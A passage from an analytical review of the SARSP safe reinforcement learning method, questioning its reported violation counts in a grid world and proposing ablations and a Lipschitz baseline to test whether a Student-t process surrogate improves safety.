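This explanation is an inference, because Hickman and colleagues don't report how often either agent used the fallback. It also fits poorly with one set of violation counts. SARSP is supposed to carry its list of unsafe moves over from training. If the agent can move in four directions, relocating two unsafe squares creates at most eight new dangerous moves, yet the GP agent had 58 violations in that case and the TP agent had 28. Perhaps the training data missed many dangerous moves, or the program didn't carry the list over. A fixed random seed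 could also explain why the GP's totals are so similar.

Hickman and colleagues also give no value for the variance cap, saying only that they estimated it empirically. If both agents had the same cap, it could have been suitable for one surrogate and useless for the other. Hickman and Lu (2024) published code and data, with instructions for repeating the experiments, in *Supplementary Material for "Hybrid Safe Reinforcement Learning"*. Running that code while recording which moves pass the test would show how often the agents used the fallback.

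### Comparisons that would settle the question

SARSP appears to have had no independent replication or later use so far, and Lancaster University's *Xavier Hickman* page lists the 2025 article as Hickman's only publication. Several changes to the experiment would help to separate the possible causes:

| Change to the experiment | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Use a TP for safety and a GP for reward, then the reverse | Which surrogate reduces violations |
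| Fit the GP's overall scale | Whether the TP adds more than an adjustable scale |
| Set each cap so that both agents admit the same share of safe moves | Whether one cap favoured the TP |
| Let the agent wait or go back when no move passes | Whether the fallback causes most violations |
| Remove the safety surrogate but keep the list of unsafe moves | Whether the surrogate prevents any violations at all |
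| Change the readings but leave their positions alone | Whether the TP copes with a faulty sensor |

The experiment also needs a baseline that uses the Lipschitz rule, which limits how steeply the safety value can change. Hickman and colleagues reject such limits as unrealistic, because a pedestrian can suddenly step in front of a car. But SARSP also rules out sudden jumps by assuming that the safety value has a finite norm under a squared exponential kernel. The Lipschitz rule holds exactly in their grid world, because moving one square can't change the distance to the nearest unsafe square by more than 1.

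An agent that moves only up, down, left or right could therefore avoid every violation without a surrogate. If its distance reading is above 1, all four neighbouring squares are safe. If the reading is 1, at least one neighbour is unsafe, and the agent can return to a square it has visited since deployment. This agent would sometimes get stuck, particularly in early episodes that start next to an unsafe square, so it might reach fewer goals than SARSP, but it would have no violations, compared with 35 for the TP agent.

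Each setting also needs many repetitions with different maps. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies another safety method, averages its results over 100 repetitions. The agent there learns a model of its environment, and a shield uses the model to block risky actions. Estimators that assumed the worst case consistent with the data did not always produce safer policies. A more cautious uncertainty estimate can thus fail to make an agent safer even when the rest of the algorithm stays the same. A test of the TP therefore has to count violations under a safety rule that the agent can't bypass.
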